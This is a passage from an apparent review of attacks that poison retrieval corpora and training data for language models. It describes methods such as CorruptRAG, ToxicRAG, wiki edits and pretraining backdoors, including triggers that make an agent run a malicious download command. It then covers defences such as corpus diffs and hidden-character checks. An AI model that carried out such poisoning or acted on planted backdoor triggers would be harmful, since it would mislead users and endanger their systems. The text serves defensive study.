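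In the CorruptRAG attack, the poisoned passage mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. Models tend to trust recent information, so this gives the model a reason to disregard the honest passages, however many there are. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the assistant. One version of the attack fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the filled-in template as ordinary prose, which also helps the passage affect related questions that the attacker did not plan for.

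With one text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of questions across three datasets and four OpenAI models, compared with 52–83% for PoisonedRAG. A plain instruction to give the attacker's answer succeeded for 64–95% and did better than PoisonedRAG in most of the tests. Zou and colleagues' view that instructions are the weaker method therefore does not hold when the attacker has only one text. But instructions are easier to detect; on Natural Questions, a model used as a detector caught 95% of them and only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts.

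Two further tests suggest that CorruptRAG works because its passages contradict the honest ones. Its success rate stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages from five to 30, although almost all of the additional passages were harmless. Giving the model extra correct text cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

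*ToxicRAG* takes the same idea further. Its single document presents the old answer as once accepted but overturned by certain events, and the new one as now endorsed by several institutions. A language model invents the events and the endorsements. Before using the document, the attacker tests it on another model and has it rewritten if that model doesn't give the wrong answer.

On four small open models, this succeeded for 86–91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. The paper also tested older attacks with one document each. Across the datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded for only 22–46% of questions and the template version of CorruptRAG for 28–58%. The CorruptRAG results are far below those Zhang, Chen and colleagues had reported, but the two studies used different models, retrievers and ways of judging success, so the gap has no single clear cause.

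The tests in *ToxicRAG* were very small. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 honest passages and 100 malicious ones, one for each target question. Poison made up nearly half of the corpus and nearly half of what the model received. The results were also unstable, with one model scoring 88% on Natural Questions in the main test but 71% in a later test with the same listed settings. That difference is larger than the attack's lead of 5–9 percentage points over its closest rival, so the paper does not establish that the story format works better than other one-document attacks.

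The MS-MARCO results, from an index of 9,139 honest passages, show a trade-off between being retrieved and changing the answer. At least one PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded for only 34–43%. At least one of the longer ToxicRAG documents reached the top five for 66% of questions, and that attack succeeded for 61–63%. Opening with the exact question makes a text easier to retrieve, while explaining away the correct answer makes the model less likely to disregard it. The retrieval figures are only a rough guide because they count any malicious document, including those written for other questions.

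### Poison that reads like ordinary text

A passage that begins by repeating a question or argues against an answer nobody has mentioned looks odd on a wiki page. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack meant to produce text that an editor or an automatic filter would be less likely to notice. The attack starts with a copy of the honest passage that ranks highest for the target question. A program replaces words in the copy, a few at a time, looking for versions that stay close to the question and still read smoothly. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim in the style of the passage. In the main tests, the attacker needs access to the retriever's internals and about 15 minutes of computing time per passage.

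Qian measured smoothness by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. Ordinary passages averaged 28.4 and the altered ones 32.4, while his version of PoisonedRAG averaged 412.6. He also asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 passages. They found 14.7% of the altered passages suspicious, compared with 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 7.3% of the ordinary passages. The difference between the altered and ordinary passages was not statistically significant, but with 150 passages of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

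The attack with smoother text was no more successful than the cruder attacks in other studies. With one malicious passage per question in a corpus of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, the malicious passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and GPT-4 judged that the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. When Qian instead counted every output that contained the false answer, the rate was 68.9%, because this simpler scoring includes outputs that mention the answer without accepting it.

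Even the 57.5% may be too high. In a control test, Qian left the false claim out of the altered passages, and GPT-4 still judged that the model had endorsed the attacker's answer for 21.3% of questions. Qian calls these successes incidental. The passages can hardly have caused the model to accept a claim they didn't contain, so some of the full attack's successes may also have had another cause.

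The attack became weaker as the corpus grew. The model endorsed the false answer for 59.8% of questions when the corpus held 100,000 passages, and for 41.5% when it held 21 million. The attack was also weaker when the target used a different retriever from the one the attacker had prepared the text for, with an average of 39.3% across five such retrievers. It sometimes failed altogether on facts the model had learned very well in training, such as the speed of light, because the model answered from its training instead of the poisoned text. An assistant for a particular brand of router has little of this protection, since its model probably learned few details about the product.

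### What happens in more realistic systems

Most experiments so far place short, ready-made texts in the index and use a single search, without the splitting and re-ranking that many working systems do. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested how these steps affect existing attacks. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% in a simple system to 13% in one with splitting and re-ranking. Across three datasets and six models, its success rate in the fuller system was 12–17%. Joint-GCG, which optimises its text against the retriever and the model together, did somewhat better at 27–37%.

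PoisonedRAG's results on Natural Questions now differ enormously from study to study:

| Study | Conditions | PoisonedRAG's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five texts per question, PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | One text, GPT-4o-mini | 69% |
| Qian | One text, Llama 2, GPT-4 as judge | 48% |
| *ToxicRAG* | One text, four small models, very small index | 30–46% |
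| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, no splitting or re-ranking | 88% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, with splitting and re-ranking | 13% |

Nie and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. Splitting can separate the part of the text that attracts the retriever from the part that contains the false answer. To measure this, they divided the similarity score of the best passage after splitting by the score of the whole document:

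SRR = max_c S(q, c) / S(q, D_adv),

where D_adv is the malicious document, c is one of its passages and q is the question. With passages of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, so even the best passage kept less than a third of the original score. In their tests, a passage needed about 0.70 to get through re-ranking reliably. The other reason is that a re-ranker reads the question and each passage together. It favours passages that make sense on their own and answer the question, and a text written only to score well on embeddings may do neither.

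The researchers then designed an attack for such systems. It optimises the text for the retriever and a re-ranker together, tries many ways of splitting it, and makes each piece complete enough to work alone. The attack succeeded for 89–96% of questions with splitting and re-ranking in place. Leaving out the optimisation for the re-ranker reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 92% to 56%, and leaving out the part that keeps each piece coherent reduced it to 43%. The attacker does not need the target's own models, but needs similar open ones or a way to query the re-ranker's scores.

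The fall from 88% to 13% probably overstates the protection that most systems get. The study used passages of 128 to 512 characters, whereas the protein help desk uses up to 2,000. PoisonedRAG's original texts each contain a question and about 30 words, roughly 250 characters in total, so a typical system would not split them. If the texts in this study were equally short, re-ranking must account for most of the drop at the larger passage sizes. But Qian found that re-ranking had a much smaller effect, reducing his attack's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. A re-ranker that selects passages that answer the question may well keep a fluent passage that answers it wrongly.

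In the test that produced the 88% attack success rate, 33% of the outputs contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 21% of the outputs must have counted both as correct and as successful attacks, because the figures add up to 121%. An output that mentions both answers is less harmful than one that gives only the false answer, so the 88% may overstate the harm.

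### Keyword search and the choice of corpus

A system can also combine embedding search with keyword search, as the Argonne assistant does. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this against an attack that uses two documents. One contains harmful instructions, such as how to get around a login system, and the other is mostly harmless and links ordinary questions to the first. The attacker optimises the wording of both for embedding search. The test corpus was 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security.

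With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts, or 38%. Thornton then scored each document d for a question q with a weighted average,

score(q, d) = α · v̂(q, d) + (1 − α) · b̂(q, d),

where v̂ is the embedding score and b̂ the keyword score, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, the two documents never appeared together. Zero successes in 50 attempts still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 7%.

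When the attacker optimised the two documents for both kinds of search, they were retrieved together in 20–44% of attempts. That test used only 2,000 documents from the same site, so some of the recovery may be due to weaker competition. It also measured only retrieval, not the model's answer. In a separate test with 15 scenarios, Thornton gave five models both documents along with harmless ones. The share of outputs containing usable harmful instructions ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. These models are newer than those in most of the other studies, but they may treat a dangerous instruction more cautiously than a wrong number in a support article.

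The benefit of keyword search depended on the corpus. In 25 attempts on a sample of Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five every time, with or without keyword search. But Thornton reports a success rate of 0% for Wikipedia, because an attack counted as successful only if the documents stayed out of the results for harmless questions, and on Wikipedia they came up for nearly all of them. Someone planting a false fact doesn't need to meet that requirement. An attacker who planted a false password-reset instruction, for example, might not mind if it also came up for questions about Wi-Fi settings.

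Adding keyword search is also unlikely to stop much poisoned text that uses the question's own words, since those words raise both its keyword score and its vector similarity score. In Qian's tests, adding keyword search lowered the attack's success rate only from 57.5% to 52.3%. Adding re-ranking too lowered it to 41.5%, but an attacker who optimised for the whole combination raised it to 44.1%.

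RAG Security Bench is a benchmark that compares 13 poisoning methods and seven defences using five datasets. According to Thornton, combinations of defences worked better in the benchmark than single ones but left some risk. Qian says the benchmark's attacks were less effective when the corpus was larger, as they were in his own tests.

Attack texts also do not transfer well between corpora. Thornton tested documents optimised for other corpora on 156,777 pages of a security company's documentation, and none worked. After he optimised them with the company's own embedding model, the retriever ranked them first or second in all scenarios, but he tried only three. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret may therefore offer some protection against highly optimised texts, though it does little against a well-informed paragraph in plain language.

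### Editing a page that is already in the corpus

All the attacks above add text. Someone with a wiki account can also alter a passage that the retriever already returns, and an insider can do the same in a company's internal documents. Replacing the original passage T with the altered passage T′ changes the corpus from D to (D \ {T}) ∪ {T′}.

The retrieval condition is easier to meet by editing a passage already in the top k than by adding a new one. An added passage has to outscore the passage currently ranked k, while an edited one only has to stay ahead of the passage ranked k + 1, because it replaces its old version. The edited passage also starts with a high score, and changing one number in a passage of 2,000 characters (about 330 words) will usually have little effect on the embedding.

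Suppose someone asks the router assistant how long to hold the reset button. The correct answer is 10 seconds, and the attacker wants the assistant to say 30. To keep the example short, the retriever returns five passages instead of eight. The scores are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Score | What it gives as the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory reset | 0.86 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | Common problems | 0.81 | 10 seconds |
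| 3 | Lost password | 0.78 | Nothing |
| 4 | Status lights | 0.74 | Nothing |
| 5 | Firmware recovery | 0.71 | Nothing |
| 6 | Moving house | 0.69 | Nothing |

The attacker has several options:

| What the attacker does | Score of the false text | Rank | False passages in the top five | Correct passages in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a loosely related passage | 0.70 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds a closely related passage | 0.83 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
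| Adds five passages that repeat the question | 0.87–0.91 | 1–5 | 5 | 0 |
| Changes 10 to 30 in "Factory reset" | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces most of "Factory reset" with a long false story | 0.68 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The loosely related passage fails however convincing it is, because the model never receives it. The closely related one reaches the model alongside two correct passages, the situation CorruptRAG's text is meant for. Five added passages push out all the unpoisoned text, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. Changing a single number gives the attacker the top position and removes one of the two correct passages. With the long false story, the passage no longer resembles the question enough to stay in the top five, so the page's advantage is lost.

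Qian comes closest to measuring this last effect. In one test, he copied the top-ranked passage for each question and added the false claim without changing any other words. The copy ranked in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. He explains that the embedding represents the whole passage, so adding a sentence can move the embedding away from the question even when the sentence fits the subject.

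A real wiki page would probably keep its rank after an edit more often than that. The passages in the test were about 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 words, so one extra sentence made up a large part of each. The original passage also stayed in the corpus and took one of the ten places. An attacker who swaps a number changes far less text than one who adds a sentence, but none of these studies measured how often a page keeps its rank after that kind of edit.

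Sharing a passage with genuine text also has disadvantages for the attacker. The false detail is a small part of what the model reads, and the surrounding text may contradict it. If the "Factory reset" page gives the 10-second figure three times and the attacker changes only one, the model receives both the true and the false figure. But the experiment with full Reddit threads showed that dilution alone does not prevent an attack.

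Splitting and re-ranking should also be less of an obstacle to a small edit than to a purpose-built text, because the unedited part of the passage already makes sense on its own and answers the question. Nie and colleagues had to build both qualities into their attack.

The effect of an edit depends mainly on how many other pages give the correct answer. For a popular router, the reset time may be on five or six pages of the wiki, and some of them will reach the model. For an older router, it may be on only one page. Changing the number there removes the only correct passage from the corpus, and the false one doesn't need to be persuasive because no other passage contradicts it.

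## How this differs from poisoning a model's training data

A false passage in a corpus leaves the language model itself unchanged. If an attacker plants text in the model's training data, training on that text changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The effect remains after training ends, and the operator cannot remove it by deleting a passage.

### How training poison works

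In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it copied from the web. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then training it to favour better answers over worse ones (preference training). Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. An attacker who can only write on the public web can mainly affect pretraining.

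Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the text it was just trained on slightly more likely. If a few hundred documents contain the same odd phrase followed by the same behaviour, the adjustments add up and the model learns to connect the two. This connection is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

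A backdoor can share components with a model's normal functions, so an engineer may not be able to cut it out as a separate part. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (weights) with triggers that make them switch to another language. The triggers worked largely through the same components that the models normally use to represent their output language.

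### The 250-document study

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs more poison as the training data grows.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make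 the model produce gibberish whenever it read the trigger.

The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the outputs by more than 50, because an increase that large meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

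The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. The team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted the results with

ASR(β, n) = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, β the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset. For 50 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 97% with 1,000 examples in total and 95% with 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

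The result is narrower than a reader might infer from the headline number. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but it has little value to someone who wants a model to recommend a product or give a wrong instruction. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models probably have. The researchers did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

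### Whether the poison survives later training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning survives later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. These made the model produce gibberish, favour a false claim or reveal the prompt. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

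The strongest evidence for survival comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, described downloading and running a script from a particular address as a routine step for a certain kind of file path. The trigger was any path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

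With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the rates look high compared with those in the retrieval studies, where one question usually gets one answer.

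The attack also needed a lot of text, since the 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full rate. These small figures are very uncertain, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and a tenth of the full amount of poison, still far more than 2,500 documents, produced a rate of only 0.8%.

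Other experiments found that clean training weakens poison considerably. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would have to guess. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the success rate of poisoned reasoning examples but left it above 50%, and made the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

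The training-data experiment most comparable to a false fact in a retrieval corpus uses no trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the share of comparisons in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice rose by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

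The two studies tested different behaviours with different poison, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 hand-written examples in each experiment, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of documents on different subjects and in different styles. Later training may be less likely to overwrite what a model learns from a varied set. On this evidence, an attacker who wants a model to give a wrong reset time for one router could not rely on poisoning its training data.

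### The two attacks compared

The table compares planted text in pretraining data with planted text in a synced corpus.

| | Training poison | Corpus poison |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | When a developer releases a model trained on it | After the next sync |
| Documents needed | 250 for gibberish after a trigger, about 500,000 for a 93% success rate in an agent | One per question in several recent attacks |
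| Questions it reaches | Prompts with the trigger, or a whole subject, in every product that uses the model | Questions similar to the passage, in assistants that copy the source |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Until a sync or the operator removes it |
| Inspection | Indirect, with scanners that miss some backdoors | Direct, because the poison is readable text |
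| Tracing an answer to it | Rarely possible | Possible if the system records what it retrieved |
| Cost of removal | Often retraining | Deleting or correcting passages |

**Timing.** In experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoors began to work partway through pretraining, once the model had seen enough poisoned documents. Users are affected only after the developer releases the model, and an attacker on the open web has to wait until then to find out whether the poison worked. An edit to a synced page often takes effect within a day, so the attacker can soon ask the assistant a question, adjust the text and try again.

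**Quantity.** CorruptRAG usually succeeded with one passage per question, and an attacker who edits an existing page may only have to change one number. The training figure of 250 counts documents that end up in the training set, and most planted text never does. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for comments on public websites as

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The three factors are the share of web pages with detected comments, the share of comments that survived text extraction, and the share of those that then passed the language and quality filters. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents through. The estimate uses simulated comments and one open filtering system, and an attacker who targeted pages with comment forms would need far fewer attempts. Even so, poisoning a retrieval corpus through a free wiki account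 is easier. Corpus poisoning has less of an advantage when the attacker wants to affect many unrelated questions, because one backdoor in a model works wherever its trigger appears.

**Reach.** A poisoned passage affects questions similar to it, usually including rephrasings, as the PoisonedRAG tests showed. In the review by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers describe broader attacks, which target unknown future questions or collect records whose contents the attacker does not know in advance. But a poisoned passage affects only assistants that copy the source, while a poisoned model may be inside thousands of products.

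**Inspection and tracing.** Performance tests do not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Specialised scanners do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring strings in them. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters whose backdoors produce fixed outputs, and it may miss triggers that vary with context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes changing triggers as difficult to detect.

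The scanner can recover fragments of the poisoned training data, but it does not identify the web page they came from or show which document led to a particular answer. In a RAG system, the operator can store the passages behind each answer and read them, though false text can still be hard to spot. The router company has 250,000 passages, and an employee who reads "hold the button for 30 seconds" will notice the error only if they know the correct time.

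**Removal.** The most reliable way to remove training poison is to train a new model without it. Machine unlearning methods are meant to take less computation by adjusting a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining". *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", notes that the methods in that study often failed even when every sample to be removed was poisoned.

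Retraining also fails if some of the poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the same trigger from it (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining did not undo the damage from manipulating 1% of the training data, even when the researchers could identify 80% of the manipulated samples. One unlearning method did remove BadNet poisoning, a standard backdoor from image recognition research, with only 10% of the manipulated samples known. Specialised removal can work in some cases, but neither result shows what would happen with a large language model.

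An operator who finds only some of the false passages in a corpus has a similar problem, because the rest can still reach the model. But once the operator deletes a passage from the index, the retriever can no longer return it.

### Between training data and live input

As with training data, an attacker plants the poison in a synced corpus before anyone asks the question. Xu and colleagues note that it can then persist across questions and sessions. But the model reads the poisoned passage during a conversation, and only when a question retrieves it, so all other questions get their usual answers.

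Testing before launch is less useful against a poisoned corpus than against poisoned training data. A model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, so any poison is already present when the finished model is tested, even if the test misses the trigger. A synced corpus can change after testing ends. Suppose the router company asks its assistant 500 questions before launch and every answer is correct. If someone changes the reset time on the wiki a week later, the test result for that question is out of date by the next morning.

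In an ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides an instruction in something the assistant reads during one session, such as an email the user asks it to summarise. The instruction usually affects only that conversation, unless the assistant saves it or acts on it. *ToxicRAG* distinguishes its own attack from prompt injection by content, because its documents state false facts and contain no commands. Injected instructions can also persist in a synced page, where they reach every user whose question retrieves the page until the operator or a sync removes them.

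Assistants that remember things about a user fall between these cases. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft review of links in 60 days of email traffic, which found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to make an assistant remember a brand as trustworthy or recommend it first. A saved instruction can affect one user's later conversations, while a passage in a shared corpus can affect every user's. Microsoft also reported that how well the prompts worked and how long they lasted varied between assistants and over time, so the count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

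### Is corpus poisoning the milder threat?

A single incident of corpus poisoning that the operator has already discovered is less serious than a change to a model's weights, because the operator can reverse it by deleting a passage. The router company can correct one page in minutes, but it cannot retrain a model that it licenses from another company, and retraining might take the developer months and a great deal of money.

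The argument is weaker for incidents that nobody has discovered. The false articles on Chinese Wikipedia stayed up for years, although any editor could have deleted them. Deleting a passage also doesn't undo what users did after reading it. Someone who followed a false instruction may already have erased their router's settings or given a password to a stranger.

A deleted passage may also come back. If an employee of the router company deletes the false passage from the corpus but not from the wiki page, the nightly job skips the page until someone edits it for any reason. The job then fetches the whole page again, including the false sentence. The protein help desk's system rebuilds its entire index whenever anything changes, so an unrelated edit elsewhere could bring a deleted passage back.

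An attacker can also repeat the edit before every nightly sync with almost no effort, and can change its wording after each failure. Someone poisoning pretraining data gets a new chance only when a developer collects data for another model. Because corpus poisoning takes so little effort and gives quick feedback, many more people can do it, including a company that simply wants more favorable recommendations for its products.

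We cannot compare how often the two attacks happen. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale training dataset, and none of the documented cases of false text in sources is a complete attack through a sync. Corpus poisoning is probably the more pressing risk for a company that runs an assistant on a public wiki, because it is easier to carry out and can target the company's own products. For the developer of a widely used model, a successful backdoor could do more damage and would be much harder to remove.

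### When the same text does both

Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia and of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and a company may sync some of the same pages into its assistant's retrieval corpus. Frontrunning has a longer-lasting effect on the training data, because the next sync can correct the corpus but not the training snapshot.

One page is unlikely to change a model's weights noticeably. Graf and colleagues tested doses as low as 0.001% of the training tokens, or about half a million tokens for their largest model. A campaign across thousands of pages could reach that amount while also supplying false passages to many retrieval corpora. The two effects could then reinforce each other. Qian's attack sometimes failed on facts the model had learned very well in training, and a model that had learned the false version would lose that protection.

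The corpus can also deliver the trigger for a backdoor that is already in the model. The rare-string trigger in the study by Hu and colleagues does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. A synced page would also work. The passage might contain nothing false, only a meaningless string, so a reviewer checking facts would have no reason to reject it. The study's tests placed the string in a short block of context next to a harmless task. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts.

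Attackers can also poison the retriever's training, since the model that computes embeddings learns from data. Xu and colleagues list an attack that plants a backdoor while a developer fine-tunes the retriever, so that a trigger in the question makes it return the attacker's passages. Cleaning the corpus removes those passages but not the backdoor, so the retriever can still favour new ones the attacker adds.

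Finally, a company may train a model on its assistant's logged answers. Suppose the router assistant answers 3,000 questions a day, 2% of them about factory resets. If a false passage about resets stayed in the corpus for one day, it could add up to 60 wrong answers to the log. That is within the range of 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo its German backdoor. The comparison is rough, though, because those examples all contained a purpose-made trigger, and the log would also contain correct answers about resets from other days.

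Plain false claims are the poison most likely to survive this route. Graf and colleagues tested having a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which resembles what an assistant does with a retrieved passage. The rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Deleting the passage from the corpus would not remove the 60 answers from the log. If the company stores the retrieved passages' identifiers with each answer, it can find those answers and leave them out of the training data.

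## Comparing the corpus before and after each sync

A sync job already works out which pages have changed, because it fetches only those. An operator who keeps the previous copy can also produce a corpus diff, which lists the passages each sync added, changed or removed. For the router company, the diff would show that the time on the "Factory reset" page changed from 10 seconds yesterday to 30 today.

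The best time to compute the diff is after the job extracts the new text but before the assistant can use it. The protein help desk's software, for example, briefly keeps the old and new indexes side by side. However, Chithari and colleagues hash whole files, so their hashes can't show which passage changed.

A diff compares the text that the sync job fetched, so it includes even false text that the new owner of a lapsed domain serves only to that job.

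### The diff step by step

Prajapati's *LiveVectorLake* (2026) describes a system that detects changes paragraph by paragraph to keep a search index fresh and preserve old versions for auditors. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on poisoning in continuously updated corpora, points out that LiveVectorLake and similar systems do not model how long users are exposed to malicious text.

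LiveVectorLake splits each document at blank lines and keeps tables, lists and code blocks whole. It normalises each paragraph by stripping whitespace and ignoring capital letters, then computes

h = SHA-256(normalise(paragraph)).

The system stores the SHA-256 hash of each paragraph in a document, in order. At the next update, it labels a paragraph "new" if its hash did not occur in the old version, "modified" if its position previously had a different hash, and "unchanged" if the same hash is in the same position. It labels an old paragraph "deleted" if its hash no longer occurs. Only new and modified paragraphs need new embeddings.

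These rules have no label for text that has moved. If a volunteer adds a line at the top of a page, every later paragraph moves down by one, and a literal reading of the rules makes nearly all of them "modified". A reviewer would have to find one altered number among many false changes. A diff meant for review should match hashes first and consider position afterwards:

1. Normalise and hash every paragraph in both versions.
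2. Pair identical hashes. Paragraphs that keep their order relative to the others are unchanged, and the rest are moved.
3. Pair each leftover new paragraph with the leftover old one that it most resembles, if any is close enough. These are changed.
4. Label the remaining new paragraphs as added and the remaining old ones as removed.

Suppose the "Factory reset" page had three paragraphs, and someone has added a line at the top and altered the reset time.

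| Paragraph on the new page | Label by position | Label by matching hashes first |
|---|---|---|
| "This page covers all models." | Modified | Added |
| "Hold the reset button for 30 seconds." | Modified | Changed (was 10 seconds) |
| "Wait until the lights flash." | Modified | Unchanged |
| "Log in with the default password." | New | Unchanged |

The diff should include text that has moved, even if its wording hasn't changed, because its meaning can depend on its location. For example, someone could move a correct instruction for one router under the heading for another.

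The operator should run the comparison on paragraphs, before the software cuts the text into passages for the index. Where passages have a fixed maximum length, one extra word near the top of a section can shift every later cut and so change the hash of every later passage.

Prajapati tested LiveVectorLake on a laptop with 100 synthetic documents in five versions each. An update reprocessed 10–15% of the content in 1.2–1.8 seconds, compared with 85–95% in 2.5–4 seconds for a common setup that re-embeds every updated document. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper reports about 12,000 stored passages in total but about 1,200 in the last version, and five versions of that size would total only 6,000. A SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes, so the router company could store one for each of its 250,000 passages in 8 megabytes.

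In a manual check of 50 updates, the system found all 147 changes and reported no false ones. Comparing hashes should produce this result, which doesn't show whether the system can recognise poisoned content.

### What normalisation can hide

Normalisation keeps trivial edits, such as an extra space, out of the diff, but it can also hide edits that matter. If the software ignores capitalisation, the diff stays empty when someone changes a default password in a document from "Router7" to "router7", even though the router would reject the new version. If the software removes all spaces, it can't distinguish a command that deletes the folder "/opt/cache" from one with a space after the first slash, which tells the computer to delete everything.

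In LiveVectorLake, such an edit would not reach the search index, because the system keeps the old text of any paragraph whose hash has not changed. The problem arises when the sync and the diff test for changes differently. The router company's job replaces a page's passages whenever the revision number changes, so it would copy the wrong password while the diff reported nothing. To prevent this, the operator can store two hashes per paragraph, one of the raw text and one of the normalised text. If only the raw hash changes, the diff lists the edit as a formatting change.

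Comparing raw with normalised text can also reveal hidden characters, since any difference means the raw text contained something unusual. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, and some letters look like others, such as the Cyrillic and Latin "a". *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for malicious instructions in web content, includes a defence that removes such characters with a standard Unicode normalisation called NFKC and a filter for control characters.

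Unusual characters can be harmless, though. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, inserted zero-width characters into documents and then cleaned them. The cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also altered characters that were in the originals. On similar text, flagging every page that cleaning changes would raise false alarms for about 3% of pages, or 30 a night if 1,000 pages change. Flagging only zero-width characters should avoid most of these. Look-alike letters are harder to remove. The study's table of 47 pairs removed 61.8% of the substitutes, and Unicode's full list removed 98.0%.

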